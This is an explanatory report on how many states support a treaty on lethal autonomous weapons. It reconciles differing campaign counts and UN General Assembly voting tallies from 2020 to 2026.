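# How many states support a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons

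## What does it mean for a state to support a treaty on autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have debated international rules for such weapons since 2013, and no treaty on them exists. Much of the tallying of who wants one comes from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, and its monitoring team, Automated Decision Research. In autumn 2026 four totals were in circulation, and a casual reader could have taken any of them for the number of states in favour:

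- 76 states had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of one particular draft text, by the count in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).
- 98 states supported a legally binding instrument halfway through a conference in Geneva that November, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.
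- 130 states had spoken in favour of a legally binding instrument at some point since the monitoring began, the figure in Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).
- 163 states voted for a resolution at the United Nations, the subject of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an agency report published by Geo News, put the number of states backing binding rules at around 100. This figure and those above can all be right, because a state can support new rules in several ways, some of which commit it to very little.

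### The weapons and the instrument

After an operator switches on an autonomous weapon, its software identifies a target from sensor data, such as camera images, radar signatures or heat shapes, and the weapon fires without a human approving the shot. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), a machine thus determines where, when and against what force is used. A remotely piloted drone does not meet the definition because a person chooses the target and fires the weapon.

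There is a wide range between the two. Katja Creutz's briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), classifies systems by the human's role. A person "in the loop" must approve each use of lethal force, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and can intervene, and a person "out of the loop" cannot intervene after activation. Artificial intelligence is common in these weapons but not essential, because a fixed sequence of steps can also make a weapon autonomous. Creutz's example is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union developed to launch a nuclear attack.

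States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a broad one: weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. A UN expert group in Geneva drafted a provisional definition in its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), which covers a combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" on its own. The experts added that nothing had reached consensus until everything had. UN documents usually say "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, but many states told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that they would rather drop "lethal", according to a digest of their submissions by Stop Killer Robots (2024). Two governments that both ask for a treaty may therefore mean somewhat different weapons.

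A legally binding instrument is a treaty, or a protocol that states attach to an existing treaty. It binds only the states that join it. A political declaration or a set of guidelines records what governments intend but does not legally bind them. Creutz takes the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy as a sign that the United States is reluctant to accept anything stronger on autonomous weapons. The word "instrument" alone can refer to either kind of document, and diplomats have relied on that ambiguity for years.

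### A total ban or two tiers

In its early years, the Stop Killer Robots campaign wanted a ban. PTV News' *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots* described it as urging talks on a treaty against the use and development of lethal autonomous weapons. By 2025, the campaign was instead pressing governments to negotiate on a "two-tier approach", which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest.

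The ICRC's June 2026 paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, describes one version of a treaty. States would prohibit weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of violating international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. The ICRC says these include unpredictable systems and systems that target humans directly. For all other autonomous weapons, states would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. The ICRC says explicitly that it does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons.

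The line between the tiers is disputed. Human Rights Watch (2022) wanted to outlaw systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, as well as any that target people. Creutz describes a narrower version gaining ground among states, which would prohibit only weapons that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law. In 2025 the British group Article 36 welcomed the draft then under discussion in Geneva but complained, in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, that it did not prohibit systems that target people. A state's support for a two-tier treaty therefore doesn't show whether it wants to outlaw such systems.

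Creutz also separates the content of the rules from their legal form. She describes African, Latin American and Caribbean states and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, as leading the camp that wants a complete prohibition by treaty. Austria, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands lead the two-tier camp, which she says prefers "treaty or soft law". The United States, Israel and Russia see no need for new binding rules. Her grouping is coarse, and she warns that national positions still seem to be changing, but it shows that a government can sincerely favour two tiers and still accept a declaration instead of a treaty.

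### Geneva: the CCW and its experts

The subject first came up in 2013 at the UN Human Rights Council, where the UN investigator Christof Heyns called for national moratoria. States preferred to handle it as a disarmament matter, and since 2014 most discussions have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts or bans weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately, and states can add protocols on particular weapons. Protocol IV banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely, and the ICRC cites it as proof that states can act early through the CCW. Supporters of a treaty want a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

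The CCW had 128 members, which it calls High Contracting Parties, in November 2026. Roughly a third of UN member states are outside it. Its parties decide by consensus, so one state's objection can block a proposal that the other 127 support. In 2022, Human Rights Watch gave four reasons to expect no treaty from the CCW: the consensus rule, the absence of deadlines, the lack of a common purpose and threats to inclusivity. Some governments also prevented debate on substance at earlier CCW meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament monitoring project.

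Consensus also leads to misleading headlines. In September 2026, The News International published *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons*, but 128 is the number of parties to the CCW. They had allowed a non-binding text to pass. Any decision in that forum would have produced the same number, which includes Russia and the United States.

States could in theory start negotiations without unanimity. Stop Killer Robots points to Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a state or group of states send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all parties for their views, and if a majority agree, which now means at least 65, a negotiating conference open to every state follows. Automated Decision Research counted 70 CCW parties among the 76, enough for a majority if they all agreed. But telling a meeting that a text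 is good enough to negotiate on is a smaller step than agreeing to a formal proposal.

The detailed work fell to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which the CCW parties set up in 2016. In 2023 they gave it the task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words held the compromise together. Governments that wanted a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft of one, and governments that did not could treat them as material for guidelines. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gathered the elements in an evolving draft, the "rolling text". According to the UN's disarmament office, in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025), the draft dealt with

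- a working characterisation of the weapons,
- the application of humanitarian law to them,
- prohibitions and restrictions,
- accountability, and
- measures to reduce risk.

States remained divided over how much to prohibit and over whether the measures should be legal or political. The group's mandate ended in 2026.

That year was also the target date for a treaty, set by UN Secretary-General António Guterres rather than the CCW. In his 2023 *New Agenda for Peace*, he urged states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. The instrument would prohibit weapons that function without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all others, which amounts to a two-tier treaty. He and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, made a joint appeal in 2023 and repeated it in 2025. In August 2026 they appealed again and called the GGE's work "an ideal basis" for negotiations.

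Neither can oblige states to do anything. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that In den Bosch said in March 2026 that governments would realistically miss the deadline, which was outside the remit of the Geneva talks anyway. In November, the CCW parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, after some objected to the word "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

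### New York: the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly includes all 193 member states and votes by majority, so no single government can block a text there. A draft resolution on weapons starts in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, which also includes every member state. The committee votes on the draft, and some weeks later the full Assembly, or plenary, votes again and adopts the resolution. The two tallies may differ because delegations can be absent or change their vote in between.

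A resolution on autonomous weapons does not create a treaty, and the General Assembly's requests so far have been modest. Its resolution 78/241 led to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report in which the Secretary-General summarised the views states had sent him. In resolution 79/62, of December 2024, the Assembly noted calls for urgent steps towards two-tier regulation. In 2025 it asked the Geneva group to complete its elements with a view to future negotiation. A government could vote for all three without committing itself to a treaty. The Assembly can convene treaty negotiations, but each state would then decide for itself whether to join any resulting treaty.

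### What a state has to do to be counted

| Form of support | What the state commits itself to | Count that rests on it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling for a ban | The position that a treaty should outlaw the weapons | The campaign's early lists |
| Calling for a legally binding instrument | The position that there should be a treaty, with its content left open | 98 and 130 |
| Declaring a given text ready for negotiation | Willingness to start from that text, sometimes with the legal form left open | 76 |
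| Voting for a UN resolution | Whatever the resolution asks for | 163 |
| Signing and ratifying a treaty | Legal obligations | None, as no treaty exists |

Only the last row has legal force. Supporters of most arms treaties are easy to count because a state signs to show that it means to join and ratifies to bind itself, and the treaty's depositary publishes the list. There is no autonomous weapons treaty to sign, so every figure rests on what diplomats have said or how they have voted. A government can go back on either without breaking any law. It can also be counted without making a statement of its own, because Automated Decision Research includes group statements, such as one from the African Group in March 2026 that stressed the group's support for a binding instrument.

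Readiness to negotiate is the form of support that observers most easily mistake for another. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating "an instrument", without specifying a binding one. Article 36 reported that France, Germany and 12 other NATO members joined the statement. The United Kingdom did not, although it had repeatedly named the CCW as its preferred forum. A year later the total reached 76. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that figure directly after a sentence about progress towards a legally binding instrument, so a reader could easily have taken all 76 states for supporters of a treaty. Automated Decision Research was more careful and acknowledged that some of the 76 had not yet explicitly supported a legal instrument. Those states do not belong among the 130 counted as supporting a treaty.

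China has said it supports a binding treaty, but only once "conditions are mature" and states have agreed on how to define the weapons and how far the rules should reach. Creutz calls these statements vague and notes that China has continued to develop autonomous weapons. In December 2024, China abstained on General Assembly resolution 79/62, even though the resolution did not oblige any state to negotiate. China could therefore arguably be included in a count of states that have spoken in favour of a treaty, but not in a count based on yes votes for the resolution.

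## How many states have declared support, and how has the count grown?

Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) surveys, country by country, what governments had said about autonomous weapons since the Human Rights Council debate of 2013. It draws on public statements, many from the General Assembly and CCW meetings. By August 2020, 97 countries had set out a view, and 30 of those had called for a ban. Nearly half of the 97 first spoke in 2013, and only four in 2019.

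Many governments had said nothing, even among parties to the CCW. Of the 125 parties at the time, 85 had stated a view somewhere, 20 had attended at least one of the eight meetings on autonomous weapons without making a statement, and 20 had attended none.

### Thirty states or more than 125

Human Rights Watch counted a government among the 30 if it had called for a ban in its own name. Fifteen of them were Latin American, and Austria was the only European Union member. Bolivia qualified because of the only comment it had made on the subject, in April 2015. China qualified although it wanted to outlaw only the use of the weapons, not their development or production. Belgium was left out because its officials had not explicitly proposed new international law, although its parliament had endorsed a ban in 2018.

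The survey treats group statements separately from its count of 30 states. The Non-Aligned Movement, with about 125 members, had called several times since 2018 for a legally binding instrument containing "prohibitions and regulations". In 2018 Benin, speaking for a group of African states, recommended opening negotiations "at the earliest". If Human Rights Watch had counted every member of the Movement as a supporter, its total would have risen from 30 to more than 125, because the 30 included Austria, Brazil and Mexico, which do not belong to the Movement.

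I would not trust either extreme.

The low figure leaves out small governments that let a regional group speak for them. The high one counts members of the Non-Aligned Movement that disagree with its position, such as India, Belarus and North Korea, which were all on a 2025 list of states opposed to a treaty. It also counts Bangladesh and Botswana, which had never said in their own names whether they wanted one. The two figures also measure support for different things, since the 30 had asked for a ban and the Movement had asked for an instrument that could permit some of the weapons under regulation.

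### The monitor's total of 130

Automated Decision Research took over the regular counting soon afterwards. Stop Killer Robots created the team in 2021 and launched it in 2022, and its tasks include tracking support for a legally binding instrument. A state can support such an instrument without wanting a total ban, so this criterion is easier to meet than the one used for the earlier count of 30.

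The monitor keeps a page on each state and classifies states by whether they have expressed support for a legally binding instrument, do not support one, or have not declared a position. Judging by its published figures, it accepts statements that a government makes alone or through a group, but a group statement does not appear to override a government's own objections, or India would be in the first class. The monitor describes its total as the states that have expressed support "since our monitoring began". The total is therefore cumulative, and a government that lost interest without announcing it could stay in the count for years.

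The fullest breakdown appears in *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also campaigns on autonomous weapons. In April 2025 it quoted the monitor's figures as 129 states in favour, 12 against and 54 undecided, though some of the "undecided" governments may have a settled policy that they have not made public. The total of 195 matches the 193 UN members plus the Holy See and the State of Palestine, and 66 per cent of these states were in favour. By August 2026 the number in favour was 130, a net gain of one in sixteen months.

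Most of the growth therefore came earlier, and part of it came from the change of question. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that most CCW parties had called for a legally binding instrument at a meeting in September and October 2021. A paper from Automated Decision Research (2022) likewise referred to "a majority of states" supporting negotiations at the time of the CCW's Review Conference in December 2021. That conference took place only sixteen months after the survey that counted 30 states. Many governments had probably wanted binding rules already but had not asked for a ban, or had asked only through a group, since dozens are unlikely to have reversed their policies in that time.

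### What the regional declarations added

Three regional texts followed in 2023 and 2024, all of which *The Political Landscape* describes:

- In February 2023, more than 30 countries met in Costa Rica for a Latin American and Caribbean conference. It adopted the Belén Communiqué, which called for the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument.
- In September 2023, the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) committed its members to work towards a treaty that would prohibit uncontrollable systems and systems that target people, and regulate the rest.
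- In April 2024, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted the Freetown Communiqué in support of negotiating a binding instrument.

These declarations are better evidence of a government's view than a line in a long Non-Aligned Movement statement, because the governments had met specifically to discuss autonomous weapons. But they can explain at most 32 of the 100 states added as the count rose from 30 to 130. Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 states, and 15 of those were already among the 30 in 2020, so the first two declarations can have added at most 18. ECOWAS had 15 members in April 2024, and only Ghana was among the 30, which leaves at most 14 more. The true total is probably smaller, since African states had already called for negotiations as a group in 2018.

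Other additions came from Asia and the Pacific. New Zealand, the Philippines and Sri Lanka had stated views by 2020 without joining the call for a ban, and by 2025 all three supported a binding instrument. Fiji and Kiribati, which do not appear in the 2020 survey, also supported one by then, and Fiji wanted negotiations to start immediately.

Support is lower among the governments that speak most in Geneva. Automated Decision Research looked at the 26 countries that were most active in the expert group's formal discussions in March 2026. Thirteen of them (half) supported a legally binding instrument, compared with two thirds of all states. Eight (nearly a third) did not, compared with 6 per cent of all states, and five had not declared a position. The total of 130 counts every government equally, so it does not show how much of the opposition comes from states that are heavily involved in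 the talks.

### From 42 to 76: readiness to negotiate on the text

The narrower count began with Brazil's joint statement of September 2025. Its 42 supporters called the rolling text "a work in progress" but said they were ready to begin negotiations on it within the CCW. According to Stop Killer Robots, the group included both states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons and states that the weapons could harm most.

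In November 2025, the group submitted its statement to the annual meeting of CCW parties as a working paper, this time on behalf of 44 states. Automated Decision Research combined the two documents' lists of supporters and counted 46 states. This implies that four states joined for the working paper and that two of the original 42 were missing from it. The total still includes those two, which may have missed a deadline or reconsidered their support.

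The largest jump came in March 2026, when 41 countries expressed support for negotiating on the text, 26 of them for the first time. That brought the total to 72. Only 15 of the 46 earlier supporters repeated their position at that session, but the monitor kept the other 31 in its count.

The African Group's statement that month probably accounts for many of the 26 newcomers, because it covered all the African parties to the CCW. Burundi, Cape Verde, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Niger and Seychelles had not attended any of the CCW's meetings on the subject between 2014 and 2019. A group statement can add such governments to the total without any of them speaking. It would be wrong to ignore them, because members are free to object to what the group says, but a group statement is weaker evidence of a government's support than a speech by its own ambassador.

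At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, Brazil presented an updated statement with 47 supporters. Four of them were new, bringing the total to 76. That total includes 70 of the 128 CCW parties, up from 66.

Human Rights Watch described the 76 as supporting "negotiations on legally binding rules", despite the monitor's caveat that not all of them had explicitly done so. France, for example, is among the 76 but has not asked for a treaty. In 2023 it said it was ready to negotiate measures on autonomous weapons without defining what the final instrument would be, and in 2025 it joined Brazil's statement, which also left the form of the instrument open.

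The 76 are therefore not simply the most committed members of the 130, although news coverage can easily give that impression. For example, Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, cited Stop Killer Robots figures that 130 countries supported a binding instrument "while more than 70" were ready to move forward with negotiations.

There is also some doubt about which text the 76 support. Their statements referred to versions discussed between May 2025 and the opening of the final session. During that session, Russia, the United States and others obtained cuts. According to Human Rights Watch, the experts removed references to the design and development of the weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability and reliability. They also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to humanitarian law. The African Group had specified that it endorsed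 the text as it stood at the start of the week. Human Rights Watch considered the final version good enough for negotiations, and most of the 76 may well have agreed, but their statements were about earlier versions.

### The 98 at the Review Conference

When the CCW's Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, Stop Killer Robots was still reporting that 130 states supported a legally binding instrument. Halfway through the week, it announced a figure of 98. The lower figure probably reflects positions at the conference, while the higher one includes positions recorded since monitoring began, so the difference is not evidence that 32 governments changed their minds in a few days. States that did not attend, or attended but did not address the question, could be in the larger total but not the smaller one.

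If all 98 states were CCW parties, they made up about 77 per cent of the convention's members, a larger share than the 130 make up of all states. But states outside the convention can attend its meetings as observers, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

Conference speeches are also harder to classify than signatures on a joint paper. One delegation may demand a binding protocol, while another may say only that it is open to one and might be equally content with guidelines. If the campaign counted both kinds of speech, 98 is an upper estimate of the states that pressed for binding rules that week.

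The Reuters report that The Express Tribune carried at the end of the conference gave a similar figure, around 100, for states that wanted legally binding rules "within a short timeframe". A state that is merely open to a protocol would hardly fit that description. The similar figures are therefore weak evidence that 98 states wanted a treaty soon, particularly as the report does not explain where its figure came from.

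| Date | Counter | Criterion | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Human Rights Watch | The state had called for a ban in its own name | 30 |
| August 2020 | Human Rights Watch | The state belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, which had called for a binding instrument | About 125 |
| April 2025 | Automated Decision Research, quoted in *The Political Landscape* | The state favoured a legally binding instrument | 129 |
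| September 2025 | Brazil and its co-signatories | The state joined the statement that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations | 42 |
| End of 2025 | Automated Decision Research | The state had joined that statement or the later working paper | 46 |
| 4 September 2026 | Automated Decision Research | The state had at some point supported negotiating on the text, alone or in a group | 76 |
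| September 2026 | Automated Decision Research | The state had expressed general support for a binding instrument since monitoring began | 130 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Stop Killer Robots | The state supported a binding instrument halfway through the Review Conference | 98 |
| 21 November 2026 | Reuters, in The Express Tribune | The state backed binding rules within a short timeframe | Around 100 |

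### Campaigners as counters

Nearly all these figures come from organisations that want a treaty and so have a reason to count doubtful cases as support. Human Rights Watch helped to launch the Stop Killer Robots campaign in 2013, and Automated Decision Research is part of it. In its August 2026 briefing, the campaign cited the figure of 130 as evidence of the majority's commitment, then told governments that "nothing less" than negotiating a binding instrument would be acceptable that year.

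This doesn't mean the counts are wrong. Human Rights Watch left Belgium off its list despite the parliamentary resolution, and Automated Decision Research itself added the caveat about the 76 states. Stop Killer Robots warned in its 2024 digest of government submissions that short summaries could not capture the nuance of each position and might contain translation errors. The clearest overstatement, that all 76 want binding rules, appeared in later accounts of the count.

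A figure does not become much more reliable because many sources repeat it. Newsweek, the Future of Life Institute and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, did not make their own counts. Newsweek took the figure of 130 from the campaign, and the Future of Life Institute took the figure of 129 from the campaign's monitor, which the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung also cites in its work on the subject.

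Country lists make the counts easier to check. The 2020 survey gives a source for each position, so a reader can see that Bolivia's entry rests on one comment from 2015 and decide whether that is enough. The monitor also published a list of the 76, and its state pages allow a similar check on the 130. With a list, a reader can separate national statements from group statements, remove the oldest ones and produce a stricter total. A foreign ministry can also ask for a correction if its country is misclassified.

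A list cannot record a position that a government has never made clear. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) recommended that states be "as transparent as possible" about the policy directions they favour. Short national statements from the 54 states that had declared nothing by April 2025, and from those that had spoken only through a bloc, would resolve more uncertainty than any refinement of the counting rules.

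## How have states voted at the UN General Assembly since 2023?

The General Assembly has considered a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023, first in the First Committee and then in plenary. Governments that have never made a statement on the subject can still vote on these resolutions. The table lists every vote up to early December 2026. Its last column shows yes votes as a share of all votes cast, including abstentions.

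| Date | Body and text | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | First Committee, draft L.56 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 92.7% |
| 22 December 2023 | Plenary, resolution 78/241 | 152 | 4 | 11 | 26 | 91.0% |
| 5 November 2024 | First Committee, draft L.77 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 16 | 91.0% |
| 2 December 2024 | Plenary, resolution 79/62 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 90.2% |
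| 6 November 2025 | First Committee, draft L.41 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 24 | 92.3% |
| 1 December 2025 | Plenary, resolution 80/57 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 16 | 92.7% |
| 29 October 2026 | First Committee, draft L.37 | 163 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 92.1% |

As of 5 December 2026, the plenary vote on the 2026 draft had either not taken place or not been reported. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) is the source for that year's committee result. It names the five states that voted against the draft but not the nine that abstained.

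### From a report to negotiations

In 2023 the Assembly mainly sought opinions on autonomous weapons. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), the draft resolution stressed an "urgent need" to address the challenges these weapons raise. It asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views and to invite views from international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry.

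The 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) described them as the first talks on autonomous weapons to include all states, even those outside the CCW. The consultations opened on 12 May 2025 with speakers including the Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC. The agenda, recorded in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), had separate items for legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions.

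Ninety-six states attended the talks, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The resolution that convened the talks had received votes from 166 states, so at least 70 of them did not attend.

In 2025 the Assembly shifted its focus back to the CCW talks in Geneva. Resolution 80/57 calls on the CCW parties to work towards completing the expert group's elements "with a view to future negotiations". It encourages states to "conduct further exchanges" but does not mandate further consultations. Its preamble notes, but does not endorse, the Secretary-General's calls for a legally binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots described the text as "a modest approach" and was disappointed that it did not reflect what the campaign saw as most states' wish to start treaty negotiations urgently.

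The 2026 draft was the first of the four texts to call directly for negotiations. According to Løvold, the First Committee wanted the CCW parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" for these weapons. The draft still left the legal form open, so a government that wanted only voluntary guidelines could vote for it.

A state that voted yes every year has asked for a report, a round of talks, a finished draft and a negotiation, but those votes did not commit it to joining a treaty.

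### Turnout

The number of yes votes has ranged from 152 to 166, and the yes share from 90.2 to 92.7 per cent of states voting. The number of states voting was 177 on four of the seven occasions. If it had been 177 every time, the same shares would have produced between 160 and 164 yes votes, a spread of four instead of 14.

The yes vote fell most sharply in 2023, from 164 in committee to 152 in plenary seven weeks later, mainly because some states that had voted yes in committee cast no vote in plenary. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) contains the committee roll call. Comparing it with the United Nations roll call for the plenary shows that 15 states voted yes in committee but not in plenary. Thirteen of them cast no vote in plenary: the Bahamas, Belize, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia,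 Malawi, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Samoa, Sierra Leone and Timor-Leste. The other two, Madagascar and South Sudan, abstained.

The Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles had not voted in committee but voted yes in plenary. The Gambia had already told the UN Secretariat that it had meant to vote yes in committee. With 15 yes votes lost and these three gained, the total fell from 164 in committee to 152 in plenary. The plenary vote fell on the Friday before Christmas, which may explain many of the absences, and all 13 absent states voted yes a year later.

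The December 2024 plenary vote had the highest number of yes votes, 166, but the lowest yes share. Seventeen states that had missed the previous plenary vote now voted yes, and four others moved to yes from abstention or opposition. Seven moved from yes to abstention. The total therefore rose by 14, but support among states that voted in both plenaries fell from 152 to 149.

Headlines from the campaign Stop Killer Robots announced 163 supporters in 2026, up from 156 at the same stage in 2025. Readers could also mistake this increase for a rise in the share of states voting yes. Eight more states voted in 2026 and seven more voted yes, so the yes share fell slightly, from 92.3 to 92.1 per cent.

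Missing a vote is also poor evidence that a state is indifferent. Sierra Leone missed the December 2023 vote, but four months later West African governments met in its capital to call for a treaty. Venezuela did not vote in either of the two previous plenaries, but it co-sponsored the 2025 draft resolution.

Apart from changes in turnout, the results have barely changed, even though the requests have become more demanding. The committee approved a request for a report by 164–5–8 in 2023 and a call for negotiations by 163–5–9 in 2026. Perhaps most governments would have accepted negotiations from the start, or perhaps they saw little downside in voting for texts that did not oblige them to accept new rules. The totals alone do not show which explanation is better, but the votes of individual states and the separate votes on paragraphs provide a little evidence.

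### Who voted no or abstained

By the end of 2025, 26 states had voted no or abstained in at least one plenary vote on autonomous weapons. The table lists all of them, using the UN's complete roll calls for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 data come from a United Nations press release, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), which lists only the states that voted no or abstained, so the other states can only be recorded as "yes or absent".

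| State | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus, Russia | No | No | No |
| North Korea | Abstained | No | No |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| United States, Burundi | Yes | Yes | No |
| China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Nicaragua, Poland | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| Argentina | Yes | Yes | Abstained |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Ukraine | Yes | Abstained | Yes or absent |
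| India | No | Abstained | Yes or absent |
| Syria | Abstained | Abstained | Yes or absent |
| Fiji | Absent | Abstained | Yes or absent |
| Mali | No | Yes | Yes or absent |
| Madagascar, Niger, United Arab Emirates | Abstained | Yes | Yes or absent |
| South Sudan | Abstained | Absent | Yes or absent |

In 2023, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted no in committee, though Niger later abstained in plenary. In October 2026, the five votes against in committee came from Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

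The most important switch was by the United States, which voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but against those of 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it also reversed its vote on a companion resolution about military uses of artificial intelligence in general. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's warning that the companion text could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The article connects that stance with President Donald Trump's aim of winning an AI race. The two reversals in one session suggest a change in American policy towards UN rules on AI as a whole, though the delegation may have had further reasons for its vote on autonomous weapons.

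Burundi's votes are harder to explain. It voted yes twice and then no in December 2025, when it also opposed the companion resolution and another on AI in nuclear command systems. Three months later the African Group, speaking for all the African parties to the CCW, backed negotiations on the Geneva draft. By October 2026 Burundi was no longer voting no.

India voted no in 2023 and abstained in 2024. In 2025 it neither voted no nor abstained, but it may have been absent, so its record does not show that it has become a supporter.

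Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained in 2024 after voting yes in 2023. All six border Russia, Belarus or Ukraine, and Human Rights Watch noted in *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) that many of that year's opponents and abstainers were investing heavily in military AI. But neither fact explains why, of the six, only Poland still abstained in 2025, when the war in Ukraine was continuing and the investment presumably was too.

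Changes in the text may partly explain the change in votes. The 2024 resolution created the New York consultations, while the 2025 one created no new process and deferred to the talks in Geneva. The 2024 text also affirmed that international criminal law applies to autonomous weapons, and the 2025 text dropped this. Governments at risk of a Russian attack might have been more comfortable with the later version, though the other five may have been absent rather than voting yes.

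States that want a treaty can also abstain. Fiji abstained in December 2024, but by 2025 it was asking for treaty negotiations to begin immediately. Iran said it abstained in 2023 partly because of how the resolution was drafted, including the lack of a definition and a reference to an event that had excluded some UN members.

### Votes on single paragraphs

Any delegation can ask for a separate vote on part of a draft resolution. The committee then decides whether to keep that part before it votes on the whole draft. A resolution has a preamble, which gives background, and numbered operative paragraphs, which contain the requests.

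In 2023 the committee held 11 such votes. No state opposed the first two operative paragraphs, and only Belarus, Mali and Russia opposed the third and fourth. India and the United Arab Emirates evidently judged the draft by more than its operative paragraphs. India abstained on all four but voted against the draft as a whole, and the United Arab Emirates supported all four but abstained on the whole.

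Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) lists the 19 separate votes held in 2024. In the plenary, the ninth operative paragraph had the weakest support, at 134–3–21, or 85 per cent of votes cast. The seventh to eleventh paragraphs each drew between 19 and 21 abstentions, compared with 15 for the whole resolution. This cluster suggests that some states objected to a connected set of provisions, most likely those on the New York consultations.

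The 2025 paragraph votes are more informative than votes on a whole resolution because states voted separately on the references to negotiations and a treaty. The plenary results below come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

| Part of resolution 80/57 | For | Against | Abstained | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
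| Preamble: notes the Secretary-General's calls for negotiations on a binding instrument | 140 | 3 | 14 | 89.2% |
| Preamble: recalls his report and welcomes the New York consultations | 141 | 1 | 15 | 89.8% |
| Operative paragraph 3: complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 138 | 5 | 14 | 87.9% |
| The resolution as a whole | 164 | 6 | 7 | 92.7% |

The paragraph on future negotiations received 26 fewer yes votes than the whole resolution, mostly because 20 fewer states took part in the paragraph vote. Nineteen states opposed the paragraph or abstained on it, while only 13 did so on the whole text. At least six of those 19 must therefore have voted for the resolution or missed the final vote. Most of them probably voted for it, since turnout was higher for the final vote.

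In 2025 the yes vote on the whole resolution overstated support for eventual negotiations by only a handful of states. About 88 per cent of states voting accepted even the most contested operative paragraph. However, that paragraph did not mention a binding treaty, and the preamble mentioned one only in noting what the Secretary-General had said.

### Voting yes without wanting a treaty

A yes vote did not always mean support for negotiating a treaty. In its explanation of vote in November 2023, the United States said it was "pleased to support" the draft because the Secretary-General's report might help the experts in Geneva. But it also told the committee that "the time is not right to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument" and rejected any parallel process outside the CCW.

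The United States preferred draft articles it had submitted in Geneva in March 2023 with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The articles were meant to clarify how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, which the American delegation said states had to do before they could responsibly negotiate a treaty. All seven sponsors voted yes in committee and in plenary that year.

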